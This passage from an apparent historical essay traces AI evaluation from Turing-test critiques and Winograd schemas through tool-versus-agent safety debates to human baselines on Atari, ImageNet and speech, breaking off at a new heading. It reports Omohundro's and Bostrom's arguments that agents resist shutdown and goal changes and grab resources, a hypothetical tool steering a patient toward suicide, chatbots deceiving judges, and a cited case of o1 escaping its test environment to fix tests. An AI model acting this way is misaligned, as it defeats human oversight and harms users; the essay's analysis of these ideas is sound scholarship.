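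Hayes and Ford also object that the game can't measure partial progress. A man who sounded wrong in 10% of what he said, they write, would almost always lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this depends on how much he says. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of giving him away, he will survive five answers 59% of the time, but thirty answers only 4%. Judges could also state how confident they are instead of giving a simple verdict, and the Loebner committee's ranking was already a graded score. (Hayes and Ford also say the machine had to succeed 70% of the time, but 30% would have been enough in Turing's forecast.) The game can therefore measure degrees of success, but a graded score is useful to researchers only if it rises as they get closer to their goal. In Shieber's story, building bigger springs would have raised the score without bringing anyone closer to flight.

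Hayes and Ford's objection to deception is harder to answer. To win, a machine has to monitor the impression it is making, hide any inhuman talent and persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine. They note that the Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. They conclude that the test calls for "an artificial con artist" rather than an artificial intelligence. Turing had accepted that a machine might need to make deliberate mistakes, which does little harm in a thought experiment but matters much more when engineers are trying to win.

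### Birds, statues and tools

Hayes and Ford compare trying to pass the Turing test with trying to build an artificial bird. Early inventors copied beaks, feathers and flapping wings, which was sensible when nobody knew which parts mattered. Inventors made faster progress after they stopped imitating birds. The Wright brothers separated the problems of lift, stability, control and power, and solved them one at a time using unnatural devices such as box kites and catapults. People consider aviation a success even though aeroplanes still can't land on a branch. Theory developed from artificial flight later helped explain how birds' wings work.

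The analogy shows that imitation can be a poor way to gain an ability, but not that it always is. The language models that passed versions of the Turing test in 2025 and 2026 had learned to converse by imitation, since they were trained to predict huge amounts of human writing.

Hayes and Ford also doubted that a humanlike machine would be worth having, since "there is no shortage of humans". They wanted machines with superhuman abilities that would amplify people's thinking as hydraulic power amplifies their muscles. This was Engelbart's goal of augmentation, and Hayes and Ford now presented it as a reason to abandon Turing's goal. They looked forward to owning several "idiot savants", each good at one job, such as preparing tax returns or mowing the lawn.

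Blay Whitby, a British philosopher of AI, made a similar argument, including the comparison with flight. He warned that researchers who imitated people would produce "intellectual statues" when the world needed intellectual tools. Some of these tools would resemble a workbench, where a person could achieve much more than they could alone. Others would run automatically and autonomously, largely out of sight. Like a machine that mows the lawn by itself, the automatic ones would not be tools in Karnofsky's sense, because no person would approve what they did. These critics rejected machines that resembled people but did not object to machines that acted on their own.

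In a footnote, Hayes and Ford apply their criticism to fears about superintelligence. They describe a common expectation that researchers would first build a human intelligence, then make it superhuman by adding memory and a better processor. They suggest that people who worried about such a machine assumed it would have "superhuman political ambition" and be open to human moral temptation. They agree that building it might be unwise, but note that even the imitation game doesn't require a machine to have ambitions.

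This is an early version of the claim that the goal of building humanlike machines shaped which dangers people looked for. The claim plausibly explains fears of a machine that resents its makers or wants to rule them. It doesn't explain Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with the wrong goal, which would be dangerous even without human traits.

### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, tried to design a test that a machine could pass without deception. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, points out that a machine in Turing's game has to invent a false identity just to answer "Tell me about your parents". The paper proposes a test that uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an example in 1972.

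The best-known schema begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". The machine has to say what is too big, and the answer is the trophy. If the last word is "small" instead, the answer is the suitcase. Each test contains only one version, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the nearer noun will be right about half the time, no better than guessing. Levesque and colleagues thought a machine could do well only if it knew something about trophies, suitcases and what it means to fit.

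Levesque and colleagues rejected sentence pairs that a program could answer by associating words. In one rejected pair, women stopped taking some pills because they were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant, so a program could answer without considering the rest of the sentence. They hoped the remaining schemas would be "Google-proof", so that searching a large body of text would not reveal the answers. A test of 50 questions would take a person about 25 minutes and need no expert judge. A machine still had to match people's near-perfect scores, but it no longer had to act like a person.

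The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest, held in 2016, opened with 60 related questions about pronouns, which were easier to collect than the schemas themselves. The best of six systems scored 58%, too low for a prize. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that one system reached 72.5% on the original schemas in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November. People score around 95%. Both systems were language models that their developers had first trained on large amounts of text and then on questions like those in the test.

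Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, agree that he was right. The models may have scored highly because some questions were flawed or because answers had leaked into the training text. Other researchers had found that simple word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 standard sentences, and that scores dropped significantly after they corrected for such problems. The models may also have picked up some of the common sense being tested, since later models of the same kind became far more capable.

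Levesque's test didn't require deception, but Kocijan and colleagues still concluded that a high score on it didn't establish common sense. Deception was therefore only part of the problem with the Turing test as a goal, because any narrow test can reward methods that raise the score without producing the ability it is meant to measure.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges at the Royal Society in London that it was human. Each judge had five minutes to question the program and a person at the same time. The organisers declared in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. They had based their pass mark, fooling 30% of the judges, on Turing's forecast.

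The result was weak evidence even by that standard. With only 30 judges, the program's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20% to 50%, and it would have failed if two of the ten judges it fooled had decided otherwise. It also wasn't clearly the first program to reach the mark. Weintraub's program had fooled half its judges in 1991, though under easier rules, and a chatbot called Cleverbot did even better in a 2011 demonstration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

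Goostman's developers had given it the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its ignorance and poor English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later asked the program whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it couldn't choose at the moment and asked where he was from. It told him that a camel had between two and four legs, perhaps three, and gave the same answer for an ant.

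*In defense of the Turing test* (Neufeld and Finnestad, 2020) quotes this exchange to show that Turing's game works well if the interrogator does the job properly. Turing imagined a persistent questioner who would follow up a poor answer, as an examiner does in an oral exam. Neufeld and Finnestad suspect that the five-minute limit helped Goostman. They also distinguish the deception Turing allowed, in which a machine hides that it is a machine, from Goostman's evasions, which hid its lack of intelligence.

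Neufeld and Finnestad see open-ended conversation as the Turing test's main strength. One of their examples is a sentence about Mike, who cuts a hole in a wall for a new window, "but it was too big". "It" could be the hole or the window, so the sentence would make a bad Winograd schema, but in a conversation the listener can ask which one is meant. They argue that people understand one another by repeatedly clearing up ambiguities like this until they are sure enough to carry on. A conversation can test whether a machine is able to reach an understanding with someone else, whereas a Winograd schema tests only what the machine understands beforehand. An interrogator can also include Winograd schemas among the questions.

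This argument strongly supports using the test to detect intelligence, provided that the interrogators are skilled and have enough time. It gives weaker support for the test as a goal for engineers, because even an expert interrogator would have to penalise a machine that gave the exact population of Norway too quickly.

### What researchers were working on

The Turing test could have harmed AI only by changing what researchers worked on or how people judged their work, and there is little evidence that it set the aims of many laboratories. Business Insider's *'Nobody' in artificial intelligence is trying to pass the Turing Test* quotes Stuart Russell, the textbook author, as saying in 2015 that "almost nobody in AI" was trying to pass it, except perhaps as a hobby. Russell thought Turing designed the test to persuade sceptics that a machine could behave intelligently without being conscious,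 not as a research agenda.

The work that attracted most of the funding supports Russell's view. Chess programs don't have to converse, and neither do systems that recognise speech, interpret photographs or apply an expert's rules to a diagnosis. Levesque told Bawagan that when he started out in the late 1970s, he worked on small problems in reasoning, not anything as huge as the Turing test. Shieber noticed that few AI researchers entered the Loebner contest. Even Hayes and Ford concede that nobody would take seriously a researcher who announced the test as an immediate goal.

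Some evidence suggests that the test did guide AI research. Hayes and Ford quote a 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg that defines AI as the enterprise of building a system that "can reliably pass the Turing Test". They also say the test still guided some long-standing research programmes, but don't name any. Whitby thought it had inspired AI until 1966, distracted researchers from more promising work until 1973, and after that distracted mainly philosophers. He took these dates from the publication of ELIZA and PARRY, not from a survey of laboratories' work, and admitted they were somewhat arbitrary. Even by his account, the test had stopped distracting most AI researchers well before Loebner offered a prize for passing it.

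There is a better case that the test affected how people judged AI, though Hayes and Ford support it more with examples than with measurements. In 1994, Frederick Allen wrote in *The Atlantic* that traditional AI was "a backwater at best", partly because nobody had written a program that could converse convincingly on even one subject. Hayes and Ford agree that this would be fair if the goal were to pass the Turing test. But by then, cameras, photocopiers and cars already used AI techniques that nobody thought of as AI.

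Their other main example is less convincing. Critics called expert systems "brittle" because they worked only in the field they were built for. Hayes and Ford blame Turing's influence for this criticism, since nobody complains that other machines do only one job. But an expert system may also give a confident wrong answer when a case falls slightly outside its rules, and a customer could reasonably object to that regardless of Turing's influence.

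The Turing test's clearest effect on what people built was therefore among the hobbyists and small developers who entered contests. It pushed them towards personas, but they had little influence on the main laboratories. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, observes that virtually every AI textbook discusses the test, yet reports of programs passing it have had relatively little effect. This makes more sense if most researchers knew the test as a famous picture of what AI might one day achieve, and worked on other things, than if they had spent decades trying to pass it.

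## The rational agent replaces the human model, and safety writers argue over tools, 1995–2019

In 1995, the year Hayes and Ford compared the Turing test to building an artificial bird, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the field's standard textbook. Like Hayes and Ford, they rejected imitation as the goal. They sorted existing definitions of AI by whether a machine should think or act, and by whether it should be measured against people or against rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows.

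| | The standard is people | The standard is rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Reason as people do, like Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver | Draw conclusions by valid logic |
| **Acting** | Behave as people do, as in the Turing test | Choose the action likely to do best |

Russell and Norvig chose acting rationally. They argued that logic covers only part of rational behaviour, since snatching your hand from a hot stove is sensible and works better if you don't reason first. They thought human behaviour was a poor standard because it suits one particular environment and comes from an evolutionary history that we mostly don't know. Rationality can be defined precisely for any environment. An ideal rational agent uses everything it has perceived and any knowledge its designers built in to choose the action it expects to score best on a performance measure.

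The leading AI textbook replaced humans with rational agents as the standard for AI, so students who learned from it could build agents without ever wanting a machine to be humanlike. This is the strongest historical objection to the claim that comparing machines with humans pushed AI towards agents.

However, the textbook's definition of an agent is so broad that it gives little reason to prefer agents over tools. One of the book's examples is a program that labels satellite photographs and whose only action is to print the label, which makes it a tool in Karnofsky's terms. The definition also doesn't cover an agent's manner, so it can't explain why developers later gave their agents personas.

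The rational agent isn't entirely independent of the human model. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes it as an abstraction that began as "an idealized model of human decision makers". This origin is only weak support for a link between the two, because economists idealised the decision maker by leaving out the ways real people fall short, and a designer who follows their model has no reason to put those back.

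### Measuring intelligence without people

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gave a formula for an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. The environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward depends on the environment, so almost any game or test fits this framework.

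In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins in each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing two wins 81% of rounds and guessing one wins only 18%. An agent that keeps count of the results can discover this and change its guess.

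The formula adds up the agent's results over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, such as the coin game. **E** contains every environment that a computer program can describe and that never pays out more than 1 in total reward.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
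- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a complex one of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns 0.6 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.075, or 77 times as much.

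Legg and Hutter reach a similar verdict on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They argue that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still play well, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers reworked it. They rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decision making but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because the simplest explanation may be false. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers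 you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and will shoot you if you accept the thirteenth. Accepting it is the intelligent choice given what you know, and a less intelligent person who missed the pattern might survive. Their measure rewards choices that should work on average, provided that simple environments deserve the most weight.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, would achieve the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate K in every case, so nobody can build AIXI, and researchers can only approximate an agent's score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "non-anthropocentric" but admit that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.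 Giving volunteers the same exam as a program is much easier, which supports the explanation that researchers compare machines with people because it takes little effort.

The Legg–Hutter measure is defined in terms of agents and makes no reference to people. Legg and Hutter concede that something might be intelligent without pursuing any objective, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. In 2010, Legg co-founded DeepMind, which soon became known for agents that learned from rewards. At least one founder of a leading laboratory therefore had a reason to build agents that didn't need to resemble people.

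### Minds unlike ours

Safety writers also pictured AI as an agent with a goal, and warned readers not to imagine it as a person. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity concerned with making advanced AI safe. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in a 2008 book about global catastrophes. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) argues that we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place, which works because human brains are so alike.

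Evolution explains the likeness. If an adaptation needs ten genes and each gene is present in half the population, only about one in 1,024 people will have all ten. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve only from parts that nearly everyone shares. AI systems have no such shared inheritance, and Yudkowsky thought two of them might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He concluded that we can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it is intelligent.

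He also cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. When people answered questions about the stories or retold them, they tended to assume Uncomp had human limits, such as being able to do only one thing at a time. This suggests that people anthropomorphize even when they know better.

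The main objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that knowing the range of possible minds doesn't help much in predicting which ones developers will build. A language model that learns from human writing may behave much more like a person than a randomly chosen design would. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he notes that engineers can design a bridge to support 30 tons even though they can't say whether an arbitrary structure would. His argument is a reason not to assume that an AI will be like us, but it doesn't establish that an AI will be unlike us.

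Yudkowsky also criticised forecasts that infer what a machine will do from what it could do. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, someone reasons that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, without giving any motive for building them.

### Goals that lead to the same behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would have certain motives unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play and win at chess. The robot will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because then it couldn't play. It will resist changes to its goal, because a future version with a different goal might stop playing. It will also try to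 acquire computers, energy and materials, because these would help it play more and better chess. Omohundro says it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", though his argument doesn't require it to have a human mind.

Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to become more consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every journey without ending up better off. A system that found this flaw in itself would have a reason to remove it. Omohundro thought such systems would end up maximising expected utility, which means choosing the action whose possible outcomes are most desirable on average, with each outcome weighted by how likely it is.

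Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that Omohundro had assumed the most important point, that advanced AI would pursue goals by acting in the world. Omohundro's paper includes this in its definition of an AI, so it doesn't show that advanced AI must be like this. Even for an agent, consistency isn't enough to explain why Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off. It resists because its goals include future games. A robot whose only goal was to find the best move in the current position could be perfectly consistent and have no reason to resist being turned off afterwards.

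In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. A planner can use these skills for any end, so a superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

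One might object that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless, or would discover moral truths and feel moved to act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine could fall short of rationality in this richer sense and still be extremely good at planning. This is a good reply, but it shows only that such a machine is possible, not that developers are likely to build one. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that his defence relies on a machine with stable final goals that override everything else, and that he says only that someone could program one.

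Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, preserving their final goals and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal might lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. For example, an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to recheck the count, because each check would make it slightly more certain that there are 32.

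The paperclip example works only if the agent keeps maximising, has nothing it would rather do, and loses nothing important by making extra checks. An agent that stopped once it was 99% sure it had met its goal would leave most of the world alone. Bostrom acknowledges that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do so easily or has equally powerful rivals. The thesis is therefore most convincing for an agent with a large, open-ended goal and far more power than anyone else.

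Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a humanlike urge. He notes that people don't usually have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but do it because not doing it would interfere with their other plans. Hayes and Ford had suggested that people who feared superintelligence were imagining a machine with human ambition. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for a similar danger by reasoning about agents and goals, without assuming ambition. They made this argument years before anyone built a capable chat assistant or programming agent, so those systems can't have prompted it.

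### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky decided that GiveWell should not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. The institute hoped to work out how to give a superhuman agent a "Friendly" goal, one it could safely be left to pursue. Karnofsky thought the chance of disaster would exceed 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because they could not test it first.

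Karnofsky thought a tool would be much safer, and that most software could already run as one. He argued that a tool should be "our default picture" of advanced AI. People could then use the tool to study how to make agents safe, and experiment before relying on the answer.

Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that developers in such a hurry wouldn't stop to apply the institute's theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. His answer is a reasonable criticism of the institute's plans, but it gives no reason to expect developers to choose tools.

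In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky disputed the claim that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. He argued that we notice the programs that give us a choice, but most don't, because human advice usually isn't worth the trouble of getting it.

Yudkowsky also thought that displaying the result could be dangerous. Google Maps can draw a route on a map, but Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people might be unable to check the explanation. Designers might then instruct the tool to choose explanations by their effect on the user. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is certain and will come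 soon, because it has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The dispute depends on whether a useful tool has to choose its output by predicting how people will react. Karnofsky's tool calculates an answer and then displays it by a fixed method, without predicting reactions, so Yudkowsky's example doesn't refute the original proposal. The example does show a real problem with extending the proposal. A fixed display is adequate for driving directions, but someone who receives a plan they can't understand must either trust it or ask for an explanation that suits them.

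*Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. A very capable tool asked for the best plan to achieve a goal may recommend turning itself into an agent, because the best plan should make good use of everything available, including the tool. A person still has to approve this, so the argument doesn't show that a tool will escape human control, only that people could turn it into an agent by following its advice.

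Yudkowsky also argued that tool AI wasn't so obvious a solution that the institute should already have discussed it. He noted that McCarthy, Minsky and Good hadn't proposed it, and that Russell and Norvig's textbook spent three and a half pages on AI risk without mentioning it as an obvious solution. These omissions are weak evidence that tools are a bad idea, but they more strongly suggest that researchers were used to thinking of advanced AI as an agent.

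### Why people might choose agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first posted in 2016, Branwen argues that tools would lose to agents even if the tools were safer. Part of the argument is economic. Waiting for human approval slows a system down, as in high-frequency trading, and people have less to contribute as the machine improves.

Branwen's example is a form of chess in which people and programs play together. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people mainly chose among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. Eventually people did little except prepare openings.

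Chess suits this argument unusually well because the players agree on what counts as winning and soon find out who won. A hospital or a court might keep a person in charge because someone has to decide what a good outcome would be, or take responsibility for a bad one. Branwen accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

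Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. A program trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would benefit from more photographs of cats, and an agent could select them. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that weren't in those games.

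But some of the actions in this second argument are harmless. For example, Branwen counts a neural network as acting when it selects which part of an image to examine more closely. A program could do that with an X-ray and still leave the treatment to a doctor, which would make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The argument shows that useful systems need to make choices while they learn and calculate, but not that they need to act in the world without approval.

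Eric Drexler, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered an alternative called comprehensive AI services. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the observation that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks. Developers can automate these tasks one by one, including the task of developing new AI systems. For example, if a customer needs a program to translate legal contracts, automated services could design, train, test and deliver it.

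On this account, AI could improve itself and eventually perform any task without a single agent in charge. Good had imagined one ultraintelligent machine designing its successor, whereas Drexler described improvement across a whole industry. Drexler accepted that people would build agents, but EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) records his view that "agents are not central, they are products", useful for providing some of the services.

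Branwen's economic argument still applies to Drexler's services. A customer who has to choose and coordinate fifty of them may prefer to pay for an agent that does the coordinating. Several single-task services could also combine into a system that does much more than anyone intended. Drexler's model shows that progress doesn't require a powerful agent, but developers could still build one if customers want it.

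### How the predictions look in 2026

Branwen's economic prediction has held up best. Developers now sell agents that write software and use websites. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives much the same explanation as Branwen, that companies are making AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Customers can want a job done without caring whether the machine resembles a person, so their demand supports the commercial explanation for agents over one based on the goal of humanlike machines.

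Karnofsky was partly right about what would come first. Early large language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could respond to questions on a wide range of subjects, though nobody had trained them to pursue a goal in the world. This counts against Yudkowsky's earlier argument, quoted by Karnofsky, that even an AI that only answered questions would need goals to decide how to think. But these models produced text, whereas the transparent planners Karnofsky had described would list possible actions with a score for each. Developers also found it easy to turn the models into agents by adding scaffolding. Later proposals such as Scientist AI are designed to keep prediction separate from action.

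Branwen's prediction about intelligence has a mixed record. Language models acquired most of their breadth by predicting a fixed collection of text, the way a tool learns in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Developers then used rewards to make them better at mathematics, programming and long tasks, as Branwen would have expected. In a later note to the essay, Branwen describes being struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky hadn't discussed this possibility in 2012. GPT-3's imitation of agents supports another rival explanation, that models picked up some of their agency from human writing.

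Drexler was right that agents would be products, often for limited jobs such as fixing a bug, and that AI would take over some of the work of developing AI. He was less accurate about how companies would divide up the work. Branwen summarises him as expecting narrow tools to win economically, but the leading companies sell general models that can translate a contract, write a program and plan a holiday. In a retrospective after the release of GPT-4, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposed expanding the usual picture of superintelligence as a single agent to include systems made up of many services. Teams of AI agents that divide up a task fit his description of such systems fairly well.

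The evidence on Omohundro's and Bostrom's predictions is harder to interpret. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Omohundro had predicted that a capable system would treat barriers as problems to solve, and o1 did something like that. But it was trying to complete a task people had given it, so the incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems will protect themselves or acquire resources without limit.

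## Human performance as the score to beat, 2012–2021

In February 2015, DeepMind published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* in *Nature*. Eight years earlier, Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, had helped define a measure of intelligence that makes no reference to people. Nobody could calculate that measure, so Legg and his colleagues compared their program with a person to show how well it played video games.

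### The Atari score

The program, a deep Q-network (DQN), received the screen's pixels and the score, and learned by trial and error which joystick movements earned points. In *Nature*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) reported testing it on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

A point in one game isn't worth the same as a point in another, so they needed a common scale. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played it about 20 times, for up to five minutes at a time. Mnih and colleagues also recorded the average score of random play. They then turned the program's average into a percentage:

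human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reprints the original scores. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, random play averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2:

100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 100 × 399.5 / 30.1 ≈ 1,327%

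In Montezuma's Revenge, the tester averaged 4,366.7 points, while random play and DQN both got nothing:

100 × (0 − 0) / (4,366.7 − 0) = 0%

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring any points. A program that starts by moving at random almost never reaches the key, so it has no points to learn from.

A very high percentage can mean that the human did badly. DQN's best result was 2,539%, in Video Pinball, where it averaged 42,684 points. The tester averaged 17,298, only 1,041 more than random play, and the formula divides by that difference. Video Pinball alone adds about 52 percentage points to DQN's average of 241% across the 49 games. The median was 93.5%. In a later experiment that began each game from a position a human expert had reached, the human score for Video Pinball was lower than the random-play score, which makes the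 denominator negative.

The time limit also affects the percentage. With five minutes to play, an improved program called Double DQN scored 135% in Beam Rider, a shooting game. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists scores for thirty minutes of play, which put Double DQN at 81%. The percentage fell because the human's points nearly tripled with the extra time, while the program's nearly doubled.

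Collecting the human scores took at most about 180 hours of play, and other researchers could then reuse them with no extra work. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) wrote that the number of papers testing programs on Atari games "exploded". In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human score in all 57 games then in use. Critics had already proposed world records as a harder standard, and the best programs of 2019 fell far short of them. But *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still includes a full table of scores against the average human. This fits the explanation that researchers compare machines with people because the comparison takes little work.

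### Photographs

The ImageNet contest ran for several years before its organisers published a human score. By then, it had probably done more than any other contest to convert researchers to deep learning. Entrants' programs learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs supplied by the organisers, then labelled new ones from a list of 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. In 2012, a deep neural network won with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2014, all the top entrants used deep neural networks.

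They added one in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), because recent progress was "easier to put in perspective" that way. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which categories were on the list. The organisers therefore relied on two annotators who had practised:

| | Practice images | Test images | Human error | Error of the 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, on the same images |
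|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1** | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| **Annotator 2** | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

Annotator 1 scored better than the machine, but Annotator 2 scored much worse. Nearly half of Annotator 2's mistakes came from overlooking the right category. Annotator 1 had trouble with animals because the list of categories includes more than 120 kinds of dog.

Later researchers mostly remembered the human error rate of 5.1%. In 2015, a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He reported an error rate of 4.94% in a paper with "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its title. The human score came from one person who had spent about 25 hours labelling photographs. With only 1,500 images, that person's true error rate could have been anywhere from about 4% to 6%, so the two scores were too close to show that Microsoft's system was better.

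ImageNet is still the most commonly reported test in computer vision, though researchers now usually allow one guess instead of five. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the 50,000 photographs that most researchers use for testing and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including 3.8% on photographs that show nothing from any category. With those photographs left out, a program that made no mistakes could match at most about 91.4% of the original labels. A program called EVA-02 matches 91.3% but does make mistakes, so it must be reproducing some of the errors in the labels. A higher score on these labels would therefore not mean better vision.

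### Telephone calls

For years, speech researchers cited an error rate of 4% for people transcribing telephone conversations, meaning roughly four wrong, missing or extra words for every hundred spoken. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) traced this number to a "personal communication" and found no study supporting it.

Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft measured the human error rate themselves. The company already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week. One week it included the standard test recordings without comment, so that the transcribers would work as they normally did. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% for calls between strangers and 11.3% for calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system scored 5.8% and 11.0%, and the company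 announced human parity.

IBM's researchers were surprised by the 5.9% figure and repeated the measurement. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, used three transcribers chosen for their past work, and a fourth checked their transcripts. The transcribers listened to each recording several times. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on conversations between strangers and 6.8% on those between friends and relatives, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's system.

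Both teams measured real human performance, but Microsoft measured professionals on an ordinary working day, while IBM took the best result from people who were being careful. Whether machines had caught up depended on which measure was used. The choice mattered most for the calls between friends, where Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers but more than even IBM's weakest transcriber made before anyone checked the work.

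Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test calls appeared in the training data, and their system was very good at memorising how particular people spoke. Their human transcribers did not have this advantage. Later in 2017, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on the same calls.

### Reading comprehension

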